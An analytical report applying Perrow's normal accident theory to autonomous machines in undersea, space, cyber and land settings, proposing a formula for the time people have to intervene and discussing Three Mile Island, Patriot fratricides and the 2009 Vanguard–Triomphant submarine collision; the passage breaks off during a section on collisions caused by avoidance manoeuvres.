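# Complexity and coupling in undersea, space, cyber and land autonomous systems

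## What complexity and coupling mean, and how Perrow charted them

Normal accident theory is an explanation of why some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999). The theory concerns two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between steps, so a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can contain it. Perrow argued that in a system with a good deal of both, several small failures will sooner or later combine into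 an accident that nobody could have foreseen or understood in time. He called this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, meaning that it is inevitable in such a system, even if it is rare.

In the mid-2010s, writers on military technology began to apply Perrow's theory to autonomous systems, meaning machines that carry out a task on their own once activated. Such machines now work under the sea, on land, in orbit and on computer networks. These settings differ greatly in how fast events move and how well people can see and reach their machines, so some may bring autonomous systems closer than others to the condition he described.

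Three Mile Island remains the standard example. Scharre (2016) describes the accident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes.

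In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. He distinguishes such accidents from the far more common component failure accident, in which one part breaks and the damage follows a path that people understand.

### What makes a system complex

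In Perrow's terms, the parts of a linear system interact mostly in expected, visible sequences, while a complex system has more interactions that are unexpected or hidden. He treats the difference as one of degree, because linear interactions predominate in all systems, even nuclear plants. Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classes the production of F-16 fighters as linear, although it is far from simple, and a university as complex, although it has little machinery by comparison.

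His entry lists the features that cause unexpected interactions. Parts are close together or share components, subsystems are interconnected, and one control may serve several purposes. Feedback loops carry effects back to earlier stages. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later process can affect the earlier one. Operators also infer the system's state from indirect signs and have a limited understanding of some of its processes.

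The book's example of proximity and indirect information is a shipping accident. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into that room, thinned in the heat and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Trained firefighters boarded later, opened a door and met a series of explosions. These came from three almost empty gas tanks that had burst in the heat behind the door, but the firefighters withdrew because they believed the oil was still producing explosive gas. The crew also made mistakes. One of them left a tied-back fire door open while escaping, and the fire spread through it. But no designer had connected the cargo to the engine room,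 and the crew could not have known at the outset that a slight jar to the hull would feed oil into it.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables many parts at once because they share a component or service. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which could withstand an earthquake, a loss of grid power or a flood below its 30-foot walls. In 2011 an earthquake caused both a loss of power and waves of more than 40 feet. The waves knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators because those generators shared the same low ground.

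Perrow is most pessimistic about the natural response, which is to add more backups. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-mode failures come from added complexity, much of which engineers introduce to prevent them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a case from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

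### What makes coupling tight

Perrow's six criteria for coupling concern time and room for manoeuvre, not how well anyone understands the system.

| Question | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Can the process wait? | No | Yes |
| Can the steps change order? | No, the sequence is fixed | Yes |
| Is there another way to reach the goal? | No, only one method works | Yes, several |
| Is there slack in supplies, equipment and staff? | Little | Some to spare |
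| Where do buffers and backups come from? | Designers must build them in beforehand | People can often find them on the spot |
| Are there substitutes? | Few, and only those planned for | Often, even unplanned ones |

Whether a process can wait is an especially important item in this list. The summary of *Normal Accidents* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, uses it alone to define tight coupling. A process is tightly coupled if, once started, it must finish within a certain time. By that definition, many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Operators can still sometimes improvise in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island the staff used two pumps that were not designed to cool a core, and although one soon failed, the other ran for days. Perrow argues that operators cannot count on such luck when the sequence is fixed and time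 is limited.

A system's coupling can also change. Air traffic control was once more tightly coupled than it is now. Dulac and colleagues describe how its designers deliberately loosened it by dividing the airspace into sectors that barely interact, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake before it mattered.

### The four quadrants

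Perrow divided his chart into four quadrants using two axes, with interactions running from linear to complex on one and coupling running from loose to tight on the other.

A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When one part fails, engineers can see what is happening but may be unable to stop the failure from bringing down the rest. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, since a stoppage halfway along has no unexpected effects at the far end and half-finished goods can wait. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts often interact in unexpected ways, but a dean can delay or retract a bad decision and a colleague can fill in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which puts it in the dangerous quadrant of the chart.

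Several of the chart's 23 entries are military or close to the domains in this report. Perrow names marine transport and weapon systems among the complex and tightly coupled systems to which his theory applies. He also writes of "complex industrial, space, and military systems" in which failures interact incomprehensibly for some critical period. The chart lists "military adventures" separately from "military early warning" and "nuclear weapons accidents", so he evidently did not regard the armed forces as one kind of system. In the later encyclopedia entry, he suggested missile defences in outer space and software failures as newer candidates for the list of risky systems.

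Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement. The axes have no units, he measured neither property, and he claimed only that the chart "suggests" which systems are most vulnerable. Later critics have tried to make it more precise. His categories are also broad. The single mark for marine transport does not show where an uncrewed submarine belongs, and the one for space missions covers both a crewed capsule and a weather satellite. New machines therefore have to be placed by applying his criteria case by case.

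### Central control against local improvisation

Complexity and tight coupling are dangerous together partly because they call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling favours central control because processes move fast in a fixed order, only the top of the organisation sees the whole, and an operator who departs from the prescribed sequence may upset everything else. In a complex system, however, small failures can interact in ways that no manual describes. Perrow argues that only the operators close to the trouble can then work out what is happening, and that they need the freedom to try something new.

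Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be both centralised and decentralised. In practice, risky systems mostly erred towards centralisation, because designers and managers like to keep power at the centre. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* concluded that only a change in the system itself could remove this paradox. Perrow reached the same conclusion. For systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended abandoning them, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

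A rival school, high reliability theory, disputes this pessimism. Its proponents hold that constant training and a shared culture of safety can teach people in the field to respond to surprises quickly and uniformly, which would give an organisation much of what it needs from each side. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is good evidence for this view. Scharre quotes testimony from 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, but had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. Discipline can clearly reduce accident rates a great deal. But the programme relies on people to inspect materials, check designs and run the boats, and it is doubtful how much of it would still work without a crew on board.

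### Scharre and UNIDIR on autonomous weapons

In October 2014, John Borrie brought the theory into the debate on autonomous weapons with a talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems at a conference of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Scharre cites the talk. UNIDIR's unsigned 2016 paper, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, also cites it, develops the same argument and acknowledges Borrie as a contributor.

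Scharre starts from what he calls damage potential, the harm a malfunctioning system could do before a human operator could correct it. This depends on the hazard of the task and on the time between failure and correction. He compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and chooses a radar itself. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. Because identical machines run identical software, a whole fleet could also make the same mistake at once. Human error seldom causes a common-mode failure on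 that scale, because thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

Scharre's main example of speed is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the US regulator's account, which others dispute, one algorithm completed a sale within 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and high-frequency trading programs then drove prices down further. People supervised the market throughout, but the programs acted faster than people could. Stock exchanges have since added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. No referee could do the same in war, so Scharre wants a person to act as the circuit breaker. He argues that if someone must approve each attack, every engagement is decoupled from the next and the weapon cannot make a series of errors unchecked.

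Scharre's best evidence for human buffers also suggests their limits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In the first case, the computer mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile, the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator accepted the computer's classification. In the second, operators responded to a false missile track by bringing the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire. The people present did not prevent the deaths in either case but, on Scharre's account, they stopped the batteries afterwards. A human buffer may therefore loosen the coupling between engagements but do very little within a single engagement, where the decision takes seconds and the computer has already classified the target.

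UNIDIR is more sceptical of the human buffer. It judges that autonomous weapons will probably be "both highly complex and very tightly coupled", with events too fast or too well hidden for operators to respond. It argues that adding a person as a backup is a form of redundancy and can make matters worse, because the operator has to anticipate a machine whose workings are obscure, often with poor feedback, and may grow complacent because the machine is usually right. It adds that a commander may prefer radio silence to supervision if surprise depends on it. This is a serious objection to Scharre's remedy, and the Patriot cases support it at least as well as they support his position.

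Both applications stretch the theory, however. UNIDIR infers tight coupling in machine learning partly from the opacity of trained networks, but opacity makes a system hard to understand, which is a matter of complexity, and does not remove the time to respond. Scharre and UNIDIR both use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example, whereas Perrow denied that it was a system accident and blamed large, avoidable mistakes. The label "autonomous weapons" is also about as broad as "marine transport". A robot that moves at walking pace within sight of its operator and a program that spreads across a network in seconds leave people very different amounts of time to intervene.

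Scharre notes in passing that communication is difficult underwater, and UNIDIR that operators may give remote submersibles more latitude because they lack regular contact with them, but neither compares domains. Air traffic control could become more loosely coupled because the sky had room for wider spacing between aircraft. Designers may have fewer such options where seawater blocks radio signals or an orbit fixes when two objects will meet. Does the physics of a domain push its systems towards one quadrant of Perrow's chart, whatever their builders intend?

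## How to measure the time people have to intervene

Comparing domains requires a measure of how long people have to stop a machine when it goes wrong. Perrow's question of whether a process can wait allows only a yes or no answer. The damage potential that Scharre describes depends partly on the time between failure and correction, but that time has several components. People may fail to intervene in time because the harm comes quickly, the fault stays hidden, the machine is out of contact, or its controllers take too long to decide. These problems have different remedies, so measuring them separately is useful.

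Nuclear engineers already do something similar for fires in nuclear plants. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute published a guideline for analyzing how operators respond to these fires. Analysts start with the "system time window", which runs from the start of an event until an action would no longer help, typically because the reactor core or a component has been irreversibly damaged. They subtract the delay before operators acknowledge an alarm or other cue to get the time available. They then compare this with the time required to work out what to do and do it, including walking to a valve and putting on protective equipment. If the time required is longer than the time available, they treat the action as certain to fail.

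The chemical industry uses a related measure called process safety time, the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety system acts. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate how much of that time remains once an alarm sounds by dividing the difference between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. For one gas compressor, the alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C, so the operator has as long as the gas takes to warm by 40 degrees. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The time available in all three of their worked scenarios was well below that, and they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective layer of protection in any of them, which leaves protection to automatic shutdown.

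### The intervention window

Operators in a control room can normally reach their controls at once. The controllers of a remote machine may have to wait, first for any contact at all and then for each message to arrive. Adding these two terms to the nuclear timeline gives a formula for the intervention window. It is a synthesis for remote machines and not an established standard:

**intervention window = time to effect − detection time − contact gap − message delay − decision time − correction time**

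Time to effect runs from the fault or wrong action to the harm. Detection time runs from the fault until a sensor or person notices it. The contact gap is the wait until controllers can next reach the machine. Message delay is the time the warning and the command that answers it spend in transit. Correction time is how long the machine takes to stop, turn or otherwise carry out the command.

A machine might develop a fault that will cause harm after 120 seconds. Its sensors take 20 seconds to detect the fault, and the warning takes 2 seconds to reach the controllers. They decide in 30 seconds, their command takes another 2 seconds to arrive, and the machine stops 10 seconds later. The response takes 64 seconds, which leaves 56 seconds to spare. The NRC guideline also expresses spare time as a percentage of the time required. Here the decision and the stop require 40 seconds, so the margin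 is 56/40, or 140%.

Suppose the same machine has just begun six hours (21,600 seconds) out of contact. The window becomes minus 21,544 seconds, so the machine would stop almost six hours after the harm. The loss of contact accounts for the whole change, because the machine and its controllers act as fast as before.

If contact comes briefly every six hours and the fault occurs at a random moment, the average wait is three hours and the longest is six. The controllers can help only if the next contact comes within 56 seconds of detection, and the chance of that is about 1 in 386.

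The contact gap and the message delay together determine a machine's reachability, which is separate from its speed. Speed includes both the time to effect and the operating tempo, which is how quickly the machine takes actions that matter. If the imagined machine did harm after 30 seconds and again every 30 seconds, the command that stopped it at 64 seconds would be too late for the first two harms but would prevent the third with 26 seconds to spare. A machine that repeats a harmful action therefore has a separate window for each harm.

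If the window is negative, people cannot intervene in time, but other protection may still work. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. The designer then has to anticipate which signs matter.

### Signal delays and contact gaps by domain

Message delay is most severe under water. Radio and light reach only tens of metres in seawater, while sound reaches tens of kilometres, according to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on networks that extend from the seabed into space. But sound travels through water at only about 1,500 metres a second, which is 200,000 times slower than radio in air, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026).

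The table shows the shortest possible delays, calculated from distance and signal speed. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds the speed of radio in air. Modems, routers and relays add further delay.

| Link | Distance | Shortest delay, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in seawater | 1 km | 0.67 seconds |
| Sound in seawater | 10 km | 6.7 seconds |
| Sound in seawater | 100 km | 67 seconds |
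| Radio on land | 10 km | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Radio to a satellite in low orbit, directly overhead | 550 km | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Radio to a satellite in geostationary orbit | 35,800 km | 0.12 seconds |
| Internet traffic through an ocean cable | 6,000 km | 30 milliseconds |

The imagined machine has 60 seconds to spare, not counting the time its messages take to travel. Under water, the two messages would use up all of that if the controllers were 45 kilometres away. The same exchange would take about half a second through a geostationary satellite and at least 60 milliseconds over the internet through the ocean cable. The satellite and cable delays hardly matter to a person who needs half a minute to decide, but they matter a good deal when the attacker and the defender are both programs. The delay in water also makes it hard to steer by continual small corrections, and *Semantic Communication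 for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes this difficulty for feedback and closed-loop control.

Low data rates add to the wait. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives rates of tens to hundreds of bits a second for sound signals that carry tens of kilometres or more. Over a few kilometres, higher frequencies allow kilobits a second, and hundreds of kilobits are possible only within a few hundred metres. A status report of 1,000 bytes would take 80 seconds at 100 bits a second, longer than the imagined machine can wait. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than two hours. Controllers at long range may therefore have to make decisions from a few numbers, without images of the scene.

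In low orbit, the contact gap matters far more than the delay. A satellite at 550 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays above the horizon of any one ground station for about 12 minutes at most. With a single station, the gap is therefore at least about 83 minutes. It can be much longer, because the Earth turns about 24 degrees during each orbit and the satellite may pass out of the station's view for several orbits in a row. Operators can shorten the gap by adding stations or relaying messages through other satellites. A geostationary satellite stays over the same point on the equator, so a station beneath it has no gap.

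Under water, the gap in contact depends more on the mission than on geometry. A vehicle may be out of touch until it surfaces or comes within range of an acoustic receiver, and its commander may have chosen not to communicate. On land and on computer networks, contact is usually continuous until terrain, jamming or damage breaks it. That gap has no planned end, so nobody can enter its length in the formula beforehand.

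### How long people take to regain control

The best measurements of human response times come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a small turn of the wheel or a press on the brake.

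Their review includes an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) of 520 takeover cases from earlier research. Mean takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. Traffic accounts for some of the variation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers without another task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case. Drivers may be quicker in real cars than in simulators, as takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds in 1,143 real-car cases from four manufacturers.

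These averages understate the time a designer should allow, because some drivers respond much more slowly than average and the first movement of the wheel only begins the correction. Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with this much time still had a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues compared the total time that experimenters recommended with the takeover times they measured. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to regain control, and the recommendations left them another 6 seconds to use it. Correction may therefore need more time than the initial response.

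People also adjust their pace to the time they have. Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, and the mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. A decision time measured in a relaxed setting therefore can't be used to calculate how much time is left in an emergency. Faster responses are not always better, because drivers under pressure tend to overreact. If the request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

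*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour requested a takeover 7 seconds, or about 190 metres, before a collision. Each driver went through nine takeovers, which combined three levels of traffic with three levels of distraction. The request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation took control, so that drivers could not learn when to expect it.

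The car experiments probably give a lower limit on the time military controllers need. A driver sits in the vehicle, sees the same road and has a steering wheel within reach, whereas a remote controller may have to work out where the machine is and what it was doing before responding. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to remote control in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Their 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four unknown tunnel environments and gave it new waypoints when they thought it was in difficulty. Novice, intermediate and expert users differed in when they intervened and how they decided to do so. Detection and decision times therefore depend on who is operating the robot, and times measured with its developers may not apply to the soldiers who use it.

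The kind of intervention matters as well. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by mental effort. Pausing takes the least, because the operator mainly has to monitor events and decide when to resume. Changing the data, rules or thresholds behind an automated process takes more, because the operator has to anticipate what the change will do.

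Nuclear analysts face similar variation among crews and allow for the slower ones. In an example from the NRC guideline, the quickest crews need 15 to 20 minutes to set a valve by hand, but all 65 crews on record finished within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35. PNNL (2024), a US government laboratory, warns that a single estimate can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. In the invented example, if one controller in ten needs 90 seconds instead of 30, that controller will act too late even though the average window is positive.

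### How long a robot can work unattended

Research on robots measures how long a person can safely leave a robot unattended. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define it as the expected time before an unattended robot's performance drops below a threshold. They pair it with interaction time, the time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance, and call the pair neglect tolerance.

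In their main experiment, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and others gave it a series of waypoints to follow. After a student finished with a robot, the software blocked access to it for a set period while the student guided a second robot or did arithmetic. The researchers measured performance as progress towards the goal relative to the most the robot could have made at top speed. In a maze of moderate complexity, a robot with waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while performance with the other two methods was at or close to zero.

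More autonomy did not improve every measure. A neglected robot returned to its peak performance soonest under joystick control. In a second experiment, eight students guided a real robot through a condemned building. Its peak performance was higher when the students gave it instructions at each junction than when they gave it waypoints, partly because errors in its estimated position put some waypoints in the wrong place. But it tolerated neglect better with waypoints.

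Neglect time and interaction time also give a rough limit, known as fan-out, on how many robots one person can manage:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a robot can work alone for as long as three interactions take, the operator can attend to three others in the meantime and manage four in all. This assumes the robots are alike and do independent work. When 24 other people managed teams of three robots, the predictions were fairly accurate in simple mazes but too pessimistic in complex ones. Under heavy workload, the operators spread the robots out and ignored any that had no goal nearby.

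*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) applies fan-out to a military swarm under one operator. A single command can direct many robots, which reduces the interaction time for each and raises the fan-out, but a mistaken command would also reach all of them.

The average workload of supervising a robot can be small. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, one task needed 21 seconds of human intervention in 2,472 seconds of running time. At that rate, ten robots would occupy an operator for 8.5% of the time. Ten robots on the most demanding of the study's four tasks would occupy an operator for 30.8%. These figures are projections from a single robot, and the paper cautions that an average does not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits. For the intervention window, the waiting time matters more than the average. If the controller of the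 imagined machine were busy with another robot for one minute, the 56-second window would pass before the controller could intervene.

Neglect time also differs from time to effect, because a robot may stop making progress without harming anyone, or perform well for an hour and then do something disastrous in a second. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that work in a chain, calculates a comparable "autonomy time" by dividing a performance buffer by the rate at which performance drifts downwards. Like Akintoye and Harrow's similar reasoning for the hot compressor, this works for steady deterioration but gives little warning of a sudden fault.

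### Understanding, harmful interventions and recovery

A long window for intervening helps operators little if they do not know what is happening, as at Three Mile Island. In Perrow's terms, the window measures part of a system's coupling but very little of its complexity. In practice, complexity and coupling affect each other, because hidden interactions make operators take longer to detect a problem and decide what to do, but nobody can say in advance how much longer.

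*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several conditions for effective oversight that measuring the available time does not capture. The operator must understand the situation correctly, have the authority and skill to act, and be willing to do so. If several people share the task, they must also coordinate. Under the NRC guideline, no amount of time makes up for failing to meet some of these conditions. For example, if a fire disables every instrument that would have alerted the operators, the analyst assumes that they will not respond.

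An intervention can also make things worse. In the guideline's example, a false high-temperature alarm leads an operator to shut down a working pump. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that human interaction may reduce a robot's performance. Even a stop command is safe only if the machine is safe when it stops, which is true of most slow ground vehicles but not of an aircraft in flight. The formula counts any command that arrives in time as a success, so even when there is ample time to intervene, someone must still judge whether the likely command would help.

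Two failures with the same window can differ in how recoverable they are. A faulty program deleting backed-up files and a missile hitting the wrong ship could both have a window of minus one minute. Someone can restore the files the next day, but the missile strike leaves nothing comparable to restore. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that stopping the source of harm may leave its earlier consequences in place, particularly once they have spread into other systems.

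The end point chosen for the time to effect can hide the difference between repairable and irreversible harm. The nuclear method typically ends its window at irreversible damage, so it leaves out harm that operators can still repair. If the window ends at the first harm of any kind, it is shorter and the same event looks more dangerous. A fair comparison between domains has to use the same end point for each and record recovery time separately. For example, operators may have equally little time to act before one satellite loses its link for an hour and before another breaks up in orbit, but only the first satellite can return to service.

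## An uncrewed undersea vehicle meets a crewed submarine

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an accidental collision between an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) and a crewed submarine. Navies disclose little about what their submarines run into, so one may have happened without becoming public. Any account of how one would unfold must therefore rely on inference from related events. Crewed submarines have hit each other while listening for other vessels, ships that would have passed safely have turned and collided, and navies have begun to arm UUVs.

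### Submarines that collided without hearing each other

On the night of 3–4 February 2009, the British and French submarines HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant* collided deep in the Atlantic. Both were nuclear-powered and would have been carrying nuclear missiles. *Vanguard* had a crew of 135 and *Le Triomphant* a crew of 111. An Agence France-Presse report, reprinted by DefenceTalk as *British, French nuclear subs collide in Atlantic* (2009), quoted experts who called the incident unprecedented.

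Both submarines were moving very slowly, and probably neither crew knew the other was there. A submarine can find objects with active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, but the pulse also reveals the sender. Missile submarines on patrol therefore rely on passive sonar, which only listens. Sound-absorbing tiles also covered both hulls. Hervé Morin, the French defence minister, said the problem was simply that nobody can detect these submarines.

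The bow of *Le Triomphant* apparently hit the starboard side of *Vanguard*, near the missile compartment. Nobody was hurt, and both boats got home under their own power, but the press put the repairs at up to £50 million. On 6 February, the French defence ministry announced that its submarine had hit a submerged object, "probably a container". The head of the Royal Navy confirmed the collision only on 16 February. Critics accused both governments of a cover-up, so the container may have been a cover story. If it was an honest guess, the French could not tell that they had hit a large submarine rather than a container.

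No equipment had to fail for this accident to happen. Each navy had made its submarine quiet to hide it from enemies, which also made it hard for the other submarine to detect.

An earlier collision between an American and a Russian submarine also seems to have involved poor detection. On 11 February 1992, a Russian Sierra-class submarine struck USS *Baton Rouge* from behind, in or near Russian territorial waters off Murmansk. Miasnikov (1993) concluded in *Submarine Collision off Murmansk* that the most likely cause was a very short detection range, since both crews were operating covertly and using only passive sonar. Warrior Maven's *What Happens When a Russian Nuclear Submarine Slams Into a U.S. Sub* reports that he put passive sonar's range for detecting a slow Sierra there at 100 to 200 metres, or less on a windy day. A Sierra is more than 100 metres long. Breaking waves in shallow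 water raise the background noise at least tenfold, and echoes from the seabed and the surface blur the signal.

Analysts disagree about what *Baton Rouge* was doing. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research centre, describes the collision as a failed American attempt to trail the Sierra. Warrior Maven doubts that the submarines were stalking each other, because the crews probably could not hear each other well enough. Either way, the sonar was not good enough to keep them a safe distance apart. Miasnikov's range is only an estimate because navies keep their submarines' noise levels secret, as Miasnikov acknowledged in a related paper.

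In March 1993, another American submarine, USS *Grayling*, collided with the Russian missile submarine *Novomoskovsk* off the Kola Peninsula.

Traffic noise can hide a submarine as well as waves can. According to TWZ's *Why Multi-Billion Dollar Nuclear Submarines Still Run Into Things Underwater*, two submarines in the busy South China Sea may pass very close to each other without either crew hearing the other. A UUV would probably be even harder to hear, because it is much smaller and typically moves slowly on an electric motor. It also has less room for the large sonar arrays that submarines use to listen.

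### What large UUVs can do

Small UUVs mostly work near a ship or a coast, but larger ones can travel far enough to reach waters where submarines patrol. Britain's XV *Excalibur* is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. The UK government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* describes it as an experimental vessel and the largest UUV the Royal Navy has tried. It can run autonomously or by remote control. In 2025, controllers in Australia steered it in British waters from about 10,000 miles away, according to TechRadar's *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine* (2026). Such long-distance control needs a radio link, which the vehicle would lose in deep water unless it trailed an antenna at the surface.

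Other navies are building similar or larger vehicles. Geekweek's *To pierwszy taki test*, a Polish report, mentions Australia's Ghost Shark, a military version of the Dive-XL made by the American company Anduril, and Boeing's much larger Orca for the US Navy. Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks in September 2025. Boeing developed Orca from a prototype, *Echo Voyager*, for which it has advertised a range of about 6,500 nautical miles. Covering that distance at 3 knots would take 90 days, but the design is diesel-electric, so the vehicle has to come up every few days to recharge its batteries. China showed large UUVs at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, but outsiders know little about their endurance or autonomy.

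Builders publish a vehicle's length and range more readily than its rules for avoiding obstacles. TWZ describes UUVs as navigating with a combination of sonars and artificial intelligence, but "artificial intelligence" could mean anything from a learned model to a fixed instruction. A simple rule would be enough to cause trouble, such as turning right whenever sonar shows something large ahead. The programmers would have chosen that response in advance, and the vehicle would determine only when to turn.

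### How allies keep their submarines apart

Allied navies keep their submarines apart so that they don't have to rely on detecting one another. In this practice, called waterspace management, a shore authority assigns each submerged boat an area, a range of depths or a moving block of water for a set period, and keeps other friendly submarines out. This also reduces the risk of attacks on friendly boats, because a commander who hears an unidentified submarine knows whether it could be friendly. Air traffic control loosened its coupling in a similar way, by dividing airspace into sectors.

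The drawback is that someone outside the submarine has to know where it is going. Britain and France were allies in 2009, but each relied on keeping its missile submarines' patrols secret. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who had commanded Britain's submarine force, recalled that his French counterpart proposed in 1984 that they share patrol information to prevent this kind of incident, but they did not reach an agreement then. Stephen Saunders, the editor of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, thought after the collision that the problem was basically procedural, and that the two navies could at least arrange to be in different parts of the ocean.

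Rivals have far less reason to make such an arrangement. A navy that disclosed its missile submarines' patrol areas would save its opponent the work of finding them. Some submarines also have orders to stay close to a rival's submarines, which assigned areas would prevent. Miasnikov warned in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* that such covert tracking could end in a collision between nuclear submarines "with unknown consequences".

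UUVs can fit into an allied scheme if they stay where their controllers put them. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so a submerged vehicle estimates its position largely from its speed and heading. An unmeasured half-knot current would put it 6 nautical miles (11 kilometres) off course after 12 hours. A vehicle that breaks down may also drift. During the war in Iran, an American official told Reuters that an older military UUV had malfunctioned on a mission more than a day earlier. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had already announced that they held an American UUV, according to Newsit's Greek report *Θρίλερ με αμερικανικό μη επανδρωμένο υποβρύχιο στα Στενά του Ορμούζ*.

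### What the law leaves unsettled

International law does little to keep two submerged craft apart where no agreement does so. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag when they pass through another state's territorial sea. On the high seas they may stay submerged and need not announce themselves. The convention also defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. Lawyers disagree about whether a vehicle with nobody on board can qualify, and a UUV's legal protection from seizure may depend on the answer.

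The international collision regulations of 1972 define a vessel as a craft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. It is debatable whether that covers a UUV carrying only sensors. Even if it does, the most useful rules would not apply to submerged craft. Two powered ships that meet head-on must both turn to starboard, and a ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it, but these rules apply only when the ships can see each other, and submerged craft can't.

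Clear rules do not always prevent confusion on the surface either. The Hudson Institute's *How Could This Happen* describes a common mistake in which one crew thinks it is being overtaken and the other thinks their courses are crossing. Each may then conclude that it should hold its course and the other ship should give way.

### When avoiding a collision causes one

Perrow used the term "non-collision course collisions" for collisions between ships that had been on courses that would have taken them safely past each other. These were most of the ship-to-ship collisions he studied, according to the encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* by Jonathan Wallace and Adam Briggle.

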